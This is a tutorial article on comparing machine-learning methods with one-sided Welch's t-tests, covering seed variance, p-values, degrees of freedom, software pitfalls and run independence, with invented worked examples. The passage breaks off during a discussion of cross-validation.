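# Comparing machine-learning methods with one-sided Welch's t-tests and Benjamini-Hochberg correction

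## What a comparison of two machine-learning methods asks

A machine-learning method is a procedure that turns data into a model, such as an image classifier or a text generator. Researchers who propose a new method usually compare it with an established one, the baseline, by running both on the same datasets and scoring the results. A method's score usually varies from run to run, so a single run of each is weak evidence of which is better. Researchers therefore often run each method a few times and use a statistical test to judge whether chance alone could explain the new method's higher average.

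Welch's t-test is one such test, and its one-sided version tests only for improvement. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), for example, uses it to compare language-model designs, each trained three times. Comparing methods on many datasets requires many tests, so researchers often use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to correct for the number of tests.

Here A is the baseline, B is the new method, and higher scores are better unless stated otherwise. A run is one complete, independent execution of a training or search procedure and yields one score.

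### Why two runs of one method differ

A program that trains a neural network sets the network's initial weights (its adjustable numbers) at random, shuffles the training examples, and often adds other noise during training. A seed, a number chosen before the run, determines all these random choices. Training with a different seed produces a different model with a different score.

Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, measured how much accuracy varies with the random seed. They trained ResNet20, a small image classifier, 100 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 91.19%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.18 percentage points. A half-point difference between one run of method A and one run of method B could easily come from the seeds.

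Fixing one source of randomness doesn't work well, because the others can still produce much of the spread in results. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained image generators while varying one source at a time, and scored them by a distance from real images, where lower is better. With every source free, the standard deviation between trained networks (a measure of spread, defined below) was 0.44. It was 0.34 when only the noise added during training varied, 0.29 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.22 when only the data order varied. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar result for language models, whose loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 with both initial weights and data order free, 0.0076 with only the weights free, and 0.0072 with only the order free. Five models per condition are too few to rank those three figures, but either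 source alone seems to produce most of the spread.

Scores may vary between runs even when the seed is fixed. Graphics processors can add up the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. The effect was small in the image generators, where 24 trainings from identical seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.047. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026), a study of share trading by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), reports a much larger effect. Repeated runs of one configuration at one seed ranged from −5.1% to +33.5% on the validation objective, probably because tiny differences compounded over 1,200 training episodes.

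Randomness also comes from outside training. A dataset is a sample from a larger set of possible examples, and the search for good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, chosen before training) involves arbitrary choices. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) therefore treats the score of the whole pipeline, including tuning, as one draw of a random variable.

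Some methods consist entirely of a search. In evolutionary search guided by a language model, for example, the model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator scores the variants, and good variants seed the next round. *ReVEL* (2026) lists three sources of chance in such a system: the initial population, the language model's sampling and the evolutionary search. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, ran one search configuration ten times on each of three tasks. On one task the runs reliably reached high scores, but on the other two several runs got stuck at poor ones. They also note that most systems report only the best of many runs, which is a poor guide to how the next run will perform.

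A method has a distribution of scores on a dataset, and each run is a draw from it. We want to know the true mean, the average over infinitely many runs, which we can't observe. A few runs can give a misleading estimate of it. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) illustrates this with three draws from each of two distributions, where the method with the lower true mean has the higher average.

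### A running example

In this invented example, methods A and B each have five runs on each of ten datasets, and every score is a percentage of correct answers. On dataset 1, A scored 71, 69, 73, 70 and 72, and B scored 75, 79, 71, 77 and 73. The table gives each method's mean, with the standard deviation in brackets, and the p-value from a one-sided Welch's t-test.

| Dataset | A | B | B minus A | p-value |
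| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 71.0 (1.6) | 75.0 (3.2) | +4.0 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 84.3 (1.0) | 87.5 (1.2) | +3.2 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 62.8 (2.0) | 66.4 (2.0) | +3.6 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 91.2 (0.8) | 92.5 (0.7) | +1.3 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 55.1 (1.5) | 57.2 (1.8) | +2.1 | 0.041 |
| 6 | 48.9 (2.4) | 50.6 (2.1) | +1.7 | 0.134 |
| 7 | 79.6 (1.1) | 80.0 (1.3) | +0.4 | 0.307 |
| 8 | 93.4 (0.6) | 93.5 (0.5) | +0.1 | 0.391 |
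| 9 | 67.7 (1.9) | 67.2 (1.7) | −0.5 | 0.664 |
| 10 | 73.5 (1.4) | 72.3 (2.0) | −1.2 | 0.846 |

### Means and spread

The **mean** is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores. On dataset 1, the mean is 355/5 = 71 for A and 375/5 = 75 for B.

The **sample variance** measures how far the runs scatter around their mean. It is the sum of the runs' squared deviations from the mean, divided by one less than the number of runs. For A, the deviations are 0, −2, 2, −1 and 1, their squares add up to 10, and the variance is 10/4 = 2.5. For B, the squares add up to 40, so the variance is 40/4 = 10. We divide by 4 rather than 5 because the runs lie closer to their own mean than to the unknown true mean, so dividing by 5 would make the variance too small on average.

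The **standard deviation** is the square root of the variance, so it is in the same units as the score. It is about 1.58 points for A and 3.16 for B. In practice, it varies widely between datasets. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) examined 25 separately pretrained copies of the language model BERT on three language tasks. Although the copies shared a training recipe, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.2 percentage points on one task, 0.5 on another and 6.1 on the third. A one-point gain would be five times the standard deviation on the first task but only about a sixth of it on the third, where it would be hard to distinguish from noise.

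The **standardised difference** is the difference between two means divided by the run-to-run standard deviation. When the two methods have different standard deviations, a common choice is to divide by the square root of the average of their variances. On dataset 1, this divisor is √((2.5 + 10)/2) = 2.5, so the observed standardised difference is 4/2.5 = 1.6. With five runs per method, this is a rough estimate of the true value.

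The **standard error** of a mean describes how much the mean would vary if someone repeated the whole set of runs. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so on dataset 1 it is about 0.71 for A and 1.41 for B. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, checks the formula on blood sugar. For a sample of 36 people with a standard deviation of 30, the formula gives 30/√36 = 5, and the means of 10,000 simulated samples of that size had a standard deviation of 5.01. Extra runs make a method's mean more precise, but they do not make the method less variable. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the standard error.

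### Hypotheses and p-values

A **null hypothesis** is the statement a test is used to reject. In a one-sided test, it is that B's true mean is no higher than A's, and the **alternative hypothesis** is that B's true mean is higher. If the null hypothesis is true for dataset 1, the observed gap of 4 points is due entirely to chance variation among the ten runs.

The **p-value** is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A one-sided test computes it by assuming that the two true means are equal, because that is the case under the null hypothesis that is hardest to distinguish from an improvement. Welch's test measures extremeness by the gap relative to its standard error. Its p-value on dataset 1 is 0.023, so if the methods had equal means and someone repeated the ten runs 1,000 times, about 23 repetitions would show a gap in B's favour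 at least this large relative to its standard error.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind it at once, including the assumption that nobody chose to present this result because its p-value was small. A p-value of 0.023 might mean that B is better, that the runs were not independent, or that the researcher tried six versions of B and showed the best.

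Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, most often 0.05. Two error rates describe such a rule:

- The **false positive rate** is how often the test rejects a null hypothesis that is true. If A and B have equal means and the test's assumptions hold, a threshold of 0.05 produces a false win for B in about 5 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment.
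- **Power** is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size. With five runs per method, normally distributed scores and a true standardised difference of 1, a one-sided t-test at 0.05 has a power of about 0.42. It would miss that improvement more often than not.

A lower threshold reduces both false positives and power. More runs raise power without raising the false positive rate, so they are worth the extra compute.

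### What a p-value is not

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.023 does not mean that the hypothesis has a 2.3% chance of being true. That chance also depends on how plausible the improvement was beforehand. Suppose that a laboratory tests 100 new methods, of which 90 are exactly as good as the baseline and 10 have a true standardised difference of 1. With five runs per method and a threshold of 0.05, the test has a 0.42 chance of detecting each real improvement. The laboratory should therefore expect 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 false positives and 10 × 0.42 = 4.2 true positives, so slightly more than half of its significant results would be false.

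The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the gain. On dataset 4 the gain is 1.3 points with a p-value of 0.013, and on dataset 1 it is 4.0 points with a p-value of 0.023. The smaller gain has the smaller p-value because the scores on dataset 4 vary much less from run to run. To judge whether B is worth adopting, a reader needs the gain and some indication of its uncertainty.

Both mistakes are old and apparently hard to correct. The American Statistical Association warned against them in a 2016 statement of six principles, listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016). *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people read such results, with more than 15,000 participants. Misunderstandings were widespread in every group, including statisticians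 and teachers of research methods.

### Three different questions

The table can serve three questions, and a paper that reports "B outperforms A" often leaves open which one it means.

**Is B better on this dataset?** Someone who has to classify blood cells, for example, cares about one dataset and can ignore the other nine rows. A single test on that dataset's ten runs is enough. The conclusion applies to the two training procedures on that dataset and doesn't establish that one particular trained model is better than another. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) treats comparing trained models as a separate problem with its own tests.

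**On which datasets is B better?** The answer is a list of datasets. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, divide the problem into counting the datasets where one method wins and identifying them. They observed that papers commonly did both by testing every dataset at 0.05 and counting the significant results. In the running example, this gives five wins, on datasets 1 to 5. Researchers combine Welch's test with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to identify the datasets where B is better.

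**Is B better on datasets in general?** Here the ten datasets are a sample from a wider population, and the aim is to draw a conclusion about datasets nobody has tried yet. That conclusion depends on how the gain varies from one dataset to the next. B has the higher mean on eight of the ten, with an average gain of 1.47 points. Running each method 500 times instead of five would measure those ten gains almost exactly, but the sample would still contain only ten datasets. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommended tests for this case that count each dataset as one observation.

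The answers can differ. B might be much better on three datasets of one kind and slightly worse on all the others. A list of wins would then be useful, but a general recommendation would be wrong. B might also have an advantage on almost every dataset that is too small to detect on any single one with five runs.

### Why ten tests need a correction

The trouble with counting results below 0.05 is that each test brings its own chance of a false win. Suppose that B has exactly the same true mean as A on all ten datasets, so that all ten null hypotheses are true. Each test avoids a false win with probability 0.95. If the tests are independent, all ten avoid one with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The chance of at least one false win is therefore

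1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

A method that performs no differently from the baseline would have about a 40% chance of "significantly" beating it on at least one dataset. The chance would be lower if the method were worse on some datasets, since a false win on those is less than 5% likely. The chance rises quickly with more datasets. For 100 true null hypotheses, Dror and colleagues put it at 99.4%, with five false wins expected.

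If all ten null hypotheses were true, five or more wins (p-values below 0.05) would occur only about 6 times in 100,000. So if the test's assumptions hold, B is almost certainly better on at least one dataset. But the count doesn't show which datasets, and one or two of the five wins could still be due to chance.

A correction makes the standard for each dataset stricter to account for the number of tests. The strictest corrections limit the chance of even one false win across all the datasets. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false wins among all declared wins, so it usually keeps more of the real ones. It cannot correct p-values that came from the wrong test.

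## How Welch's t-test works

The p-values in the running example came from Welch's t-test, which compares the gap between two means with the gap that run-to-run variation alone would usually produce. Bernard Welch developed it because the older Student's t-test assumes that both sets of scores have the same variance. In *The significance of the difference between two means*, Welch (1938) warned that Student's test can mislead when the variances differ, and said that separate variance estimates are less liable to bias. A new training method may well change the spread of its scores as well as their average, so equal variances are seldom a safe assumption.

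Take an invented dataset in the same format as the running example but separate from its ten rows. Each method has five runs.

| Method | Scores | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 71.0, 72.4, 70.6, 71.8, 71.2 | 71.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 71.6, 72.6, 73.6, 74.6, 75.6 | 73.6 | 2.5 |

### From the scores to a p-value

**The difference of means.** B's mean is 73.6 − 71.4 = 2.2 points higher.

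**Its standard error.** Write s_A² and s_B² for the two sample variances, and n_A and n_B for the numbers of runs. The squared standard error of A's mean is s_A²/n_A = 0.5/5 = 0.1, and that of B's mean is s_B²/n_B = 2.5/5 = 0.5. An error in either mean shifts the gap, so for independent runs these two quantities add up:

standard error = √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B) = √(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.775.

B contributes five-sixths of the sum. If the variances stayed the same, five more runs of B would therefore reduce the standard error to about 0.59, while five more runs of A would only reduce it to 0.74.

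**The t statistic.** This is the gap divided by its standard error:

t = 2.2 / 0.775 = 2.84.

**The degrees of freedom.** The standard error is an estimate from ten scores, and sometimes it is much too small by chance, which makes t large. If the standard error were exact, t would follow a normal distribution when the true means are equal, and a value above 2.84 would have a probability of only 0.002. Student's t distribution allows for the error in this estimate. It is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has heavier tails, and its degrees of freedom determine how heavy they are. The formula in the next part gives 5.54 degrees of freedom here.

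The one-sided p-value is the area under this t distribution to the right of the observed t. For t = 2.84 and 5.54 degrees of freedom, it is about 0.016. A two-sided test would add the equal area below −2.84 and give 0.032. When B has the lower mean, t is negative and the one-sided p-value is above 0.5, as on datasets 9 and 10 of the running example.

The same steps reproduce the table's figure for dataset 1. The gap is 4 points and the standard error is √(0.5 + 2) = 1.58, so t = 2.53. With 5.88 degrees of freedom, p is 0.023.

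### Where the degrees of freedom come from

To shorten the formula, write u_A for s_A²/n_A and u_B for s_B²/n_B. The degrees of freedom, ν, are then

ν = (u_A + u_B)² / [u_A²/(n_A − 1) + u_B²/(n_B − 1)].

In the worked example, this is 0.6² / (0.1²/4 + 0.5²/4) = 0.36/0.065 = 5.54. The formula is called the Welch-Satterthwaite approximation, after Welch and F. E. Satterthwaite, who worked on it independently.

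The derivation uses the chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of the squares of k independent standard normal values. It has mean k and variance 2k. If X is a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom, then an independent standard normal value divided by √(X/k) has a t distribution with k degrees of freedom. So if the squared standard error is distributed like a multiple of a chi-squared variable, the t statistic follows a t distribution.

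Suppose a single method's n scores are normally distributed with true variance σ², and let s² be their sample variance. Then (n − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, so s² has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴/(n − 1).

Welch's squared standard error is the sum u_A + u_B, and the two parts usually have different multipliers. Such a sum has no simple distribution. The approximation replaces it with a single variable, c times a chi-squared variable with ν degrees of freedom, and chooses c and ν to give the right mean and variance. Let U_A = σ_A²/n_A and U_B = σ_B²/n_B be the true values that u_A and u_B estimate. The two conditions are:

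- for the mean, cν = U_A + U_B;
- for the variance, 2c²ν = 2U_A²/(n_A − 1) + 2U_B²/(n_B − 1).

Squaring the first equation and dividing it by half the second eliminates c, and leaves

ν = (U_A + U_B)² / [U_A²/(n_A − 1) + U_B²/(n_B − 1)].

The true variances are unknown, so the last step is to replace them with the sample variances. *Te Test* (2022), which proposes an alternative to Welch's test, gives much the same derivation. The degrees of freedom, ν, in effect measure how stable the estimated squared standard error is, since its variance divided by the square of its mean is 2/ν.

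The result always lies between the smaller of n_A − 1 and n_B − 1 and the total n_A + n_B − 2. To see why, let w be A's share of the squared standard error, u_A/(u_A + u_B). The formula becomes

1/ν = w²/(n_A − 1) + (1 − w)²/(n_B − 1).

With five runs each, ν = 4/(w² + (1 − w)²). This equals 8 when the two methods contribute equally and falls towards 4 as one of them dominates. In the worked example w is 1/6, which gives 5.54 again. For any numbers of runs, w² + (1 − w)² is at most 1, so ν can't fall below the smaller n − 1. Its maximum is n_A + n_B − 2, reached when w = (n_A − 1)/(n_A + n_B − 2). *Why Welch's test is Type I error robust* (Derrick, Toher and White, 2016) gives the same condition as a ratio of variances, s_A²/s_B² = n_A(n_A − 1)/(n_B(n_B − 1)), which means equal sample variances when the numbers of runs are equal.

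The lower limit matters in practice when the baseline is deterministic. If A gives the same score every time, u_A is zero and the test has n_B − 1 degrees of freedom. Running A more times would then not change the p-value, because all the uncertainty is in B.

The degrees of freedom don't have to be a whole number. Derrick and colleagues note that textbooks often round them down, a practice that dates from printed tables, while statistical software normally uses the fractional value. Rounding 5.54 down to 5 would raise the p-value from 0.016 to 0.018.

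### Why the test is approximate

Even when the scores are exactly normal, the derivation makes two approximations. It replaces a sum of two scaled chi-squared variables with a single scaled chi-squared variable that matches the sum's mean and variance but not its whole shape. It also uses sample variances where the formula requires the true ones, so ν varies between repetitions of the experiment.

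The Behrens-Fisher problem is to find an exact test, meaning one whose false positive rate is exactly 0.05 when the means are equal, whatever the two true variances are. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Behrens-Fisher problem*, Walter Behrens posed the problem while working on crop data, and Ronald Fisher gave it its modern form. In 1964, Yuri Linnik and colleagues showed that a solution based only on the two sample means and variances exists if one sample size is odd and the other even. According to the entry, the problem is still open when both sizes are odd or both are even, as when each method has five runs.

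Exact tests are easy to construct if some information is discarded. With equal numbers of runs, for example, a researcher could pair the runs of A and B at random and apply a one-sample t-test to the five differences. For normal scores, this test is exact, with 4 degrees of freedom, but its p-value depends on the pairing. On the worked dataset, the one-sided p-value can range from 0.003, when the runs are paired in rank order (best with best, worst with worst), to 0.049, when one order is reversed. Encyclopedia of Mathematics mentions simple tests by Maurice Bartlett, Henry Scheffé and others, which also use more than the means and variances, and notes that they usually have less power.

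*The Generalization of Student's Problem When Several Different Population Variances Are Involved* (Welch, 1947) develops a series solution as a better approximation, but the series converges rapidly only for large samples, so it is not much help with five runs. Derrick and colleagues also give an earlier formula of Welch's for the degrees of freedom, which replaces each n − 1 with n + 1 and subtracts 2 at the end. On the worked dataset it gives 6.31 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.014, so the choice of formula makes little difference here.

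This algebra does not give the size of the error when there are few runs. For this reason, Knopov and Shvai, who apply one-sided Welch tests to repeated training runs, treat the false positive rate as approximate and check it by simulation.

### How Student's test differs

Student's test assumes one common variance and estimates it by pooling the two samples:

s_p² = [(n_A − 1)s_A² + (n_B − 1)s_B²] / (n_A + n_B − 2).

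Its standard error is s_p√(1/n_A + 1/n_B), and it always has n_A + n_B − 2 degrees of freedom.

When both methods have n runs, the pooled variance in Student's test is the average (s_A² + s_B²)/2. The squared standard error is that average times 2/n, or (s_A² + s_B²)/n, which is the same as in Welch's test. The two tests therefore have the same t, and only their degrees of freedom can differ. On the worked dataset, both tests give t = 2.84, but Student's test has 8 degrees of freedom instead of Welch's 5.54, which lowers p from 0.016 to 0.011.

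When the methods have different numbers of runs, t differs as well. The table uses the worked example's means and variances and changes only each method's number of runs.

| Runs of A | Runs of B | Welch: t | df | p | Student: t | df | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 2.84 | 5.54 | 0.016 | 2.84 | 8 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.34 | 2.25 | 0.065 | 3.60 | 11 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.41 | 8.33 | 0.004 | 2.29 | 11 | 0.022 |

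The second row is the dangerous case, and it's a plausible design, with ten runs of a stable baseline (A) that takes little compute and three of an erratic new method (B) that takes much more. The pooled variance depends mostly on A's ten runs, so it is only 0.86, about a third of B's own variance of 2.5. Student's test therefore understates the uncertainty in B's mean, which is the less certain of the two, and gives a p-value about thirty times smaller than Welch's. Derrick and colleagues simulated one such case, with groups of 100 and 5 scores and the smaller group twice as variable, and a two-sided Student's test at 0.05 produced false positives 29.5% of the time.

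In the third row, Student's test understates the evidence instead. B has most of the runs and the larger variance, so the test overestimates the noise in A's three runs.

### Running the test in software

SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, has a function that runs either test. If `a` and `b` are the lists of scores, the one-sided Welch test for an improvement is

`scipy.stats.ttest_ind(b, a, equal_var=False, alternative='greater')`

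On the worked dataset, this returns t = 2.84, a p-value of 0.016 and 5.54 degrees of freedom. B has to come first because `'greater'` tests whether the first sample has the higher mean. Swapping the lists gives a p-value of 0.984.

The most common mistake is to leave out `equal_var=False`. SciPy then assumes equal variances and runs Student's test without any warning. An example in its documentation draws samples of 500 and 100 values from distributions with the same mean, but the smaller sample's distribution has twice the standard deviation. Student's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.052, and Welch's gives 0.191. R uses Welch's test by default, as *Always use Welch's t-test instead of Student's t-test* points out, so the same analysis can give different answers in the two languages. If a paper reports only "a t-test", the degrees of freedom usually show which test it used, since a fractional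 value such as 5.54 indicates Welch's.

Researchers can make other mistakes when they have only summary figures, for instance because the baseline's results come from a published table. SciPy's function for this case, `ttest_ind_from_stats`, takes the mean, standard deviation and number of runs for each method. It also assumes equal variances by default.

Welch's t-test uses the sample standard deviation, with n − 1 as the divisor. The Python library NumPy divides by n by default, so the user has to write `np.std(scores, ddof=1)`. Dividing by n makes t too large by a factor of √(n/(n − 1)), which is 1.12 with five runs and 1.22 with three. On the worked dataset, this error lowers the p-value from 0.016 to 0.011.

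Entering standard errors in place of standard deviations causes a much larger error. Many papers report results as "73.6 ± 0.7" without specifying whether 0.7 is a standard deviation or a standard error. If it is a standard error, the function divides by √n a second time, so with five runs t is too large by a factor of √5. The worked example would then have t = 6.35 and a p-value of about 0.0005. Multiplying a published standard error by √n recovers the standard deviation.

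### The two-standard-deviations rule

Some papers use a rule of thumb instead of the test. Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026), in *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, trained neural networks to compress the outlines of inkjet droplets, with three seeds per configuration. They call a difference significant only if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation. They apply this rule without exception, so they report several promising results as null.

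How strict the rule is depends on the number of runs. With n runs per method, the standard error is the pooled standard deviation times √(2/n). A gap of exactly two pooled standard deviations therefore has

t = 2/√(2/n) = √(2n).

The table gives the corresponding one-sided p-value, assuming equal sample variances so that Welch's and Student's tests agree. The last column gives the gap needed for p = 0.05.

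| Runs per method | t at a gap of 2 SDs | One-sided p | Gap needed for p = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.092 | 2.92 SDs |
| 3 | 2.45 | 0.035 | 1.74 SDs |
| 5 | 3.16 | 0.007 | 1.18 SDs |
| 10 | 4.47 | 0.00015 | 0.78 SDs |

With three runs, the rule is close to a conventional one-sided test. With two runs it is too lenient, and with ten it is so strict that differences backed by overwhelming evidence would fail it. It is already too strict for the worked dataset, which has five runs. The pooled standard deviation there is √1.5 = 1.22, so the gap of 2.2 points is only 1.8 standard deviations and fails the rule, although Welch's p-value is 0.016.

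The p-value of 0.035 for three runs assumes equal sample variances. If one method accounts for nearly all the variance, the degrees of freedom approach 2 and the p-value approaches 0.067. Hashemi and colleagues also count differences in either direction, which doubles the false positive rate to about 7% per comparison when the true variances are equal.

In one of their results, on a measure of how well a model's internal map groups similar droplets, a five-dimensional version scored 0.569 (standard deviation 0.023) and a two-dimensional version scored 0.502 (standard deviation 0.046). The gap is 1.8 pooled standard deviations, so it fails the rule. Welch's test gives t = 2.26 with 2.9 degrees of freedom and a one-sided p-value of about 0.056. The two methods agree here, but with ten runs and the same means and standard deviations, the gap would still fail the rule while the p-value would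 be below 0.001.

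## What counts as an independent run

Welch's test calculates the standard error using each method's variance divided by its number of runs. This is correct only if the scores are independent, meaning that one run's error gives no information about another's. The scores must be independent both within each method and between the two methods.

The test can't detect whether runs are independent, because its only input is two lists of numbers. If someone enters each of the ten scores on dataset 1 of the running example twice, the means stay at 71 and 75, but the sample size becomes ten runs per method instead of five. The p-value falls from 0.023 to about 0.001, although the duplicates add no information about either method. Real mistakes are usually milder, because the extra scores have something in common with scores already in the list but aren't exact copies.

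### What a shared error does to the test

Suppose that a method's n scores each have variance σ² and that every two of them have the same positive correlation ρ. Each score is then the true mean plus two errors: a shared error, identical for all n scores, with variance ρσ², and a separate error with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging reduces only the separate errors, so the variance of the mean is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

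The shared error moves all the scores together and adds nothing to their scatter. The sample variance s² therefore estimates only (1 − ρ)σ². In terms of s², the variance of the mean is

s² × (1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ)).

When a method's scores have correlation ρ with each other, the variance of their mean is estimated by s²(1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ)). A t-test uses only s²/n and leaves out the second term, which doesn't shrink as n grows. With five scores per method and ρ = 0.2, the variance of the mean is 0.45/0.2 = 2.25 times what the test uses, so t is too large by a factor of 1.5. A one-sided test at 0.05 then produces false positives about 12% of the time, assuming equally good methods, normal scores, and shared errors that are unrelated between methods. With twenty such scores per method, the rate rises to about 25%.

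### Variation between runs and between test items

Which errors count as shared depends on the claim. Williams borrows the distinction between fixed and random factors from experimental design. Fixed factors are the specific things being compared, such as methods A and B. Random factors take values from a large set, and the experimenter wants to generalise to values not yet tried. For a claim about training methods, the seed is a random factor, so the experiment has to repeat training. For a claim about two existing models, the models are fixed and the test items are the random factor.

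Knopov and Shvai put both kinds of variation into one model. Each run has a true score, which it would get on an unlimited supply of test items. This varies between runs with variance σ². The observed score, from a finite test set, differs from the true score by an error with average variance v. If every run gets its own fresh sample of test items,

variance of a run's score = σ² + v.

For accuracy, v is about p(1 − p)/m, where p is the accuracy and m is the number of test items. Adding runs reduces the effect of both parts on a method's mean, but adding test items reduces only v.

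For a method with 90% accuracy, a between-run standard deviation of 1 percentage point and 1,000 test items per run, item sampling contributes a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.95 points. The mean of five runs therefore has a standard error of √((1 + 0.9)/5) = 0.62 points. Ten times as many test items would reduce this to 0.47, and an unlimited number to 0.45. Ten runs with 1,000 items each would give 0.44, so in this example doubling the runs reduces the standard error slightly more than any increase in test items.

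Welch's test doesn't need separate estimates of σ² and v, because the scatter between runs already includes both.

Usually all runs use the same test set, and a difficult set lowers every score. Knopov and Shvai deal with this by treating the test set as fixed. Given that set, separate training runs are still independent and Welch's test still applies, but it tests the difference between the methods on that set only. If the set is equally hard for both methods, its effect cancels in the difference. If it happens to contain many questions of a kind that one method handles well, more runs won't remove that method's advantage, and the variation between runs won't reveal it.

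Resampling the test items can show how much the result would change with other questions from the same source, but researchers need other benchmarks to check whether that source represents the intended task. The argument also requires the test set to be independent of the runs, and it isn't if researchers use it to choose which saved version of each model to keep.

It's a mistake to add v to the observed variance when runs share a test set. Across the 25 BERT models that Knopov and Shvai examined, the standard deviation of accuracy on a sentiment task was 0.5 points. For 872 test sentences, the formula for v gives a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The real scores vary less because the models agree on most sentences, with all 25 classifying the same 82% correctly. Adding v would more than quadruple the variance.

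### Intervals that resample only test items

When researchers have trained each method only once, they often measure uncertainty with a bootstrap over test items. They draw items from the test set at random with replacement, recompute the difference between the methods, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the results forms a 95% interval, which should contain the true difference in 95% of experiments.

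Knopov and Shvai simulated this for detectors scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. The two methods had equal true means, and all runs used the same 4,000 test items. With a between-run standard deviation of 0.01, the intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time. That percentage hardly changed from two to twelve runs per method.

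More runs don't improve coverage because they shrink the interval as fast as they shrink the actual error. If the errors are normal, 53% coverage means the interval is about 2.7 times too narrow. Its width didn't depend on the between-run standard deviation because the procedure never resamples runs. The interval is valid for choosing between two finished models, but not for claims about the methods that produced them.

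Resampling both runs and items works better, though not with very few runs. In the same simulation, coverage was 84% with two runs per method and 94 to 95% with five to eight. With n runs, the bootstrap understates the variance of a mean by a factor of (n − 1)/n, which is one half for two runs. For two or three runs, Knopov and Shvai recommend the interval from Welch's test instead.

### Scores that are not separate runs

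The table shows how many independent scores per method some common designs provide for a claim about training methods.

| Design, for each method | Scores available | Independent runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One training, tested on 1,000 questions | 1,000 | 1 |
| One training, scored at its last ten checkpoints | 10 | 1 |
| Five trainings, each model evaluated ten times | 50 | 5 |
| One search that evaluates 500 candidate programs | 500 | 1 |

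A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. Successive checkpoints from one training run share their initial weights and most of their training history, so they also share most of their errors. When a model's answers involve chance, as with a language model that samples its text, repeated evaluations measure that model more precisely, but they don't show how another training run would turn out. The remedy in each of these designs is to reduce the scores to one number per run before testing, by averaging or by another rule fixed in advance.

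In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with random rewards. They started from 25 checkpoints saved during the main pretraining of the language model OLMo-2 and 12 from a later phase. They trained each checkpoint with the same eight seeds, for a total of 296 runs, and scored each run on 200 arithmetic problems. To compare the phases, they averaged the scores for each seed over the checkpoints in each phase, which left eight values per phase. They note that 200 test questions are not 200 independent training seeds. The conclusion is limited to the checkpoints they studied, and more seeds would not show whether another pretraining run of the same model would develop in the same way.

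Even for a claim about finished models, the test items may not be independent. Williams compares four classifiers that judge whether a particular mouse is visible in each second of video. The test set has 20,343 examples, but they come from 176 combinations of a mouse and a two-minute clip. Because neighbouring seconds are nearly identical, he averages the results within each combination and uses the 176 averages as his observations.

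Many experiments start from a single pretrained model and fine-tune it (train it further on a specific task) with several seeds. Whether these count as independent runs depends on whether the claim is about pretraining or fine-tuning. Knopov and Shvai analysed 125 models, made by fine-tuning each of the 25 BERT models five times. The pretraining seed accounted for 38% of the variance in accuracy on two tasks and 13% on the third.

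Suppose someone compares two pretraining methods by pretraining one model with each and fine-tuning each model five times. Each method's five scores share the same pretraining error, so ρ is about 0.38 on the first two tasks. By the formula above, the true variance is about four times what the test uses, and a one-sided test at 0.05 produces false positives about 19% of the time. This design has only one independent run per method, so no test can separate the effect of the pretraining method from chance variation in its single pretraining run.

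If A and B are two ways of fine-tuning, both can start from the same pretrained model, and five fine-tunings count as five valid runs. The claim then applies only to fine-tuning that model, which may happen to suit B. Knopov and Shvai conclude that a run must include every random stage that the compared methods repeat. Using one pretrained model on all ten datasets also correlates the datasets' p-values, which matters when correcting for the number of tests.

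### Cross-validation and repeated splits

In five-fold cross-validation, a researcher divides the data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. This yields five scores per method. Any two training sets share three of their four parts (75%), so an unrepresentative group of examples affects several scores at once. With ten folds, the overlap is 89%. Repeated random splits of one dataset have the same problem, and their test sets overlap too.

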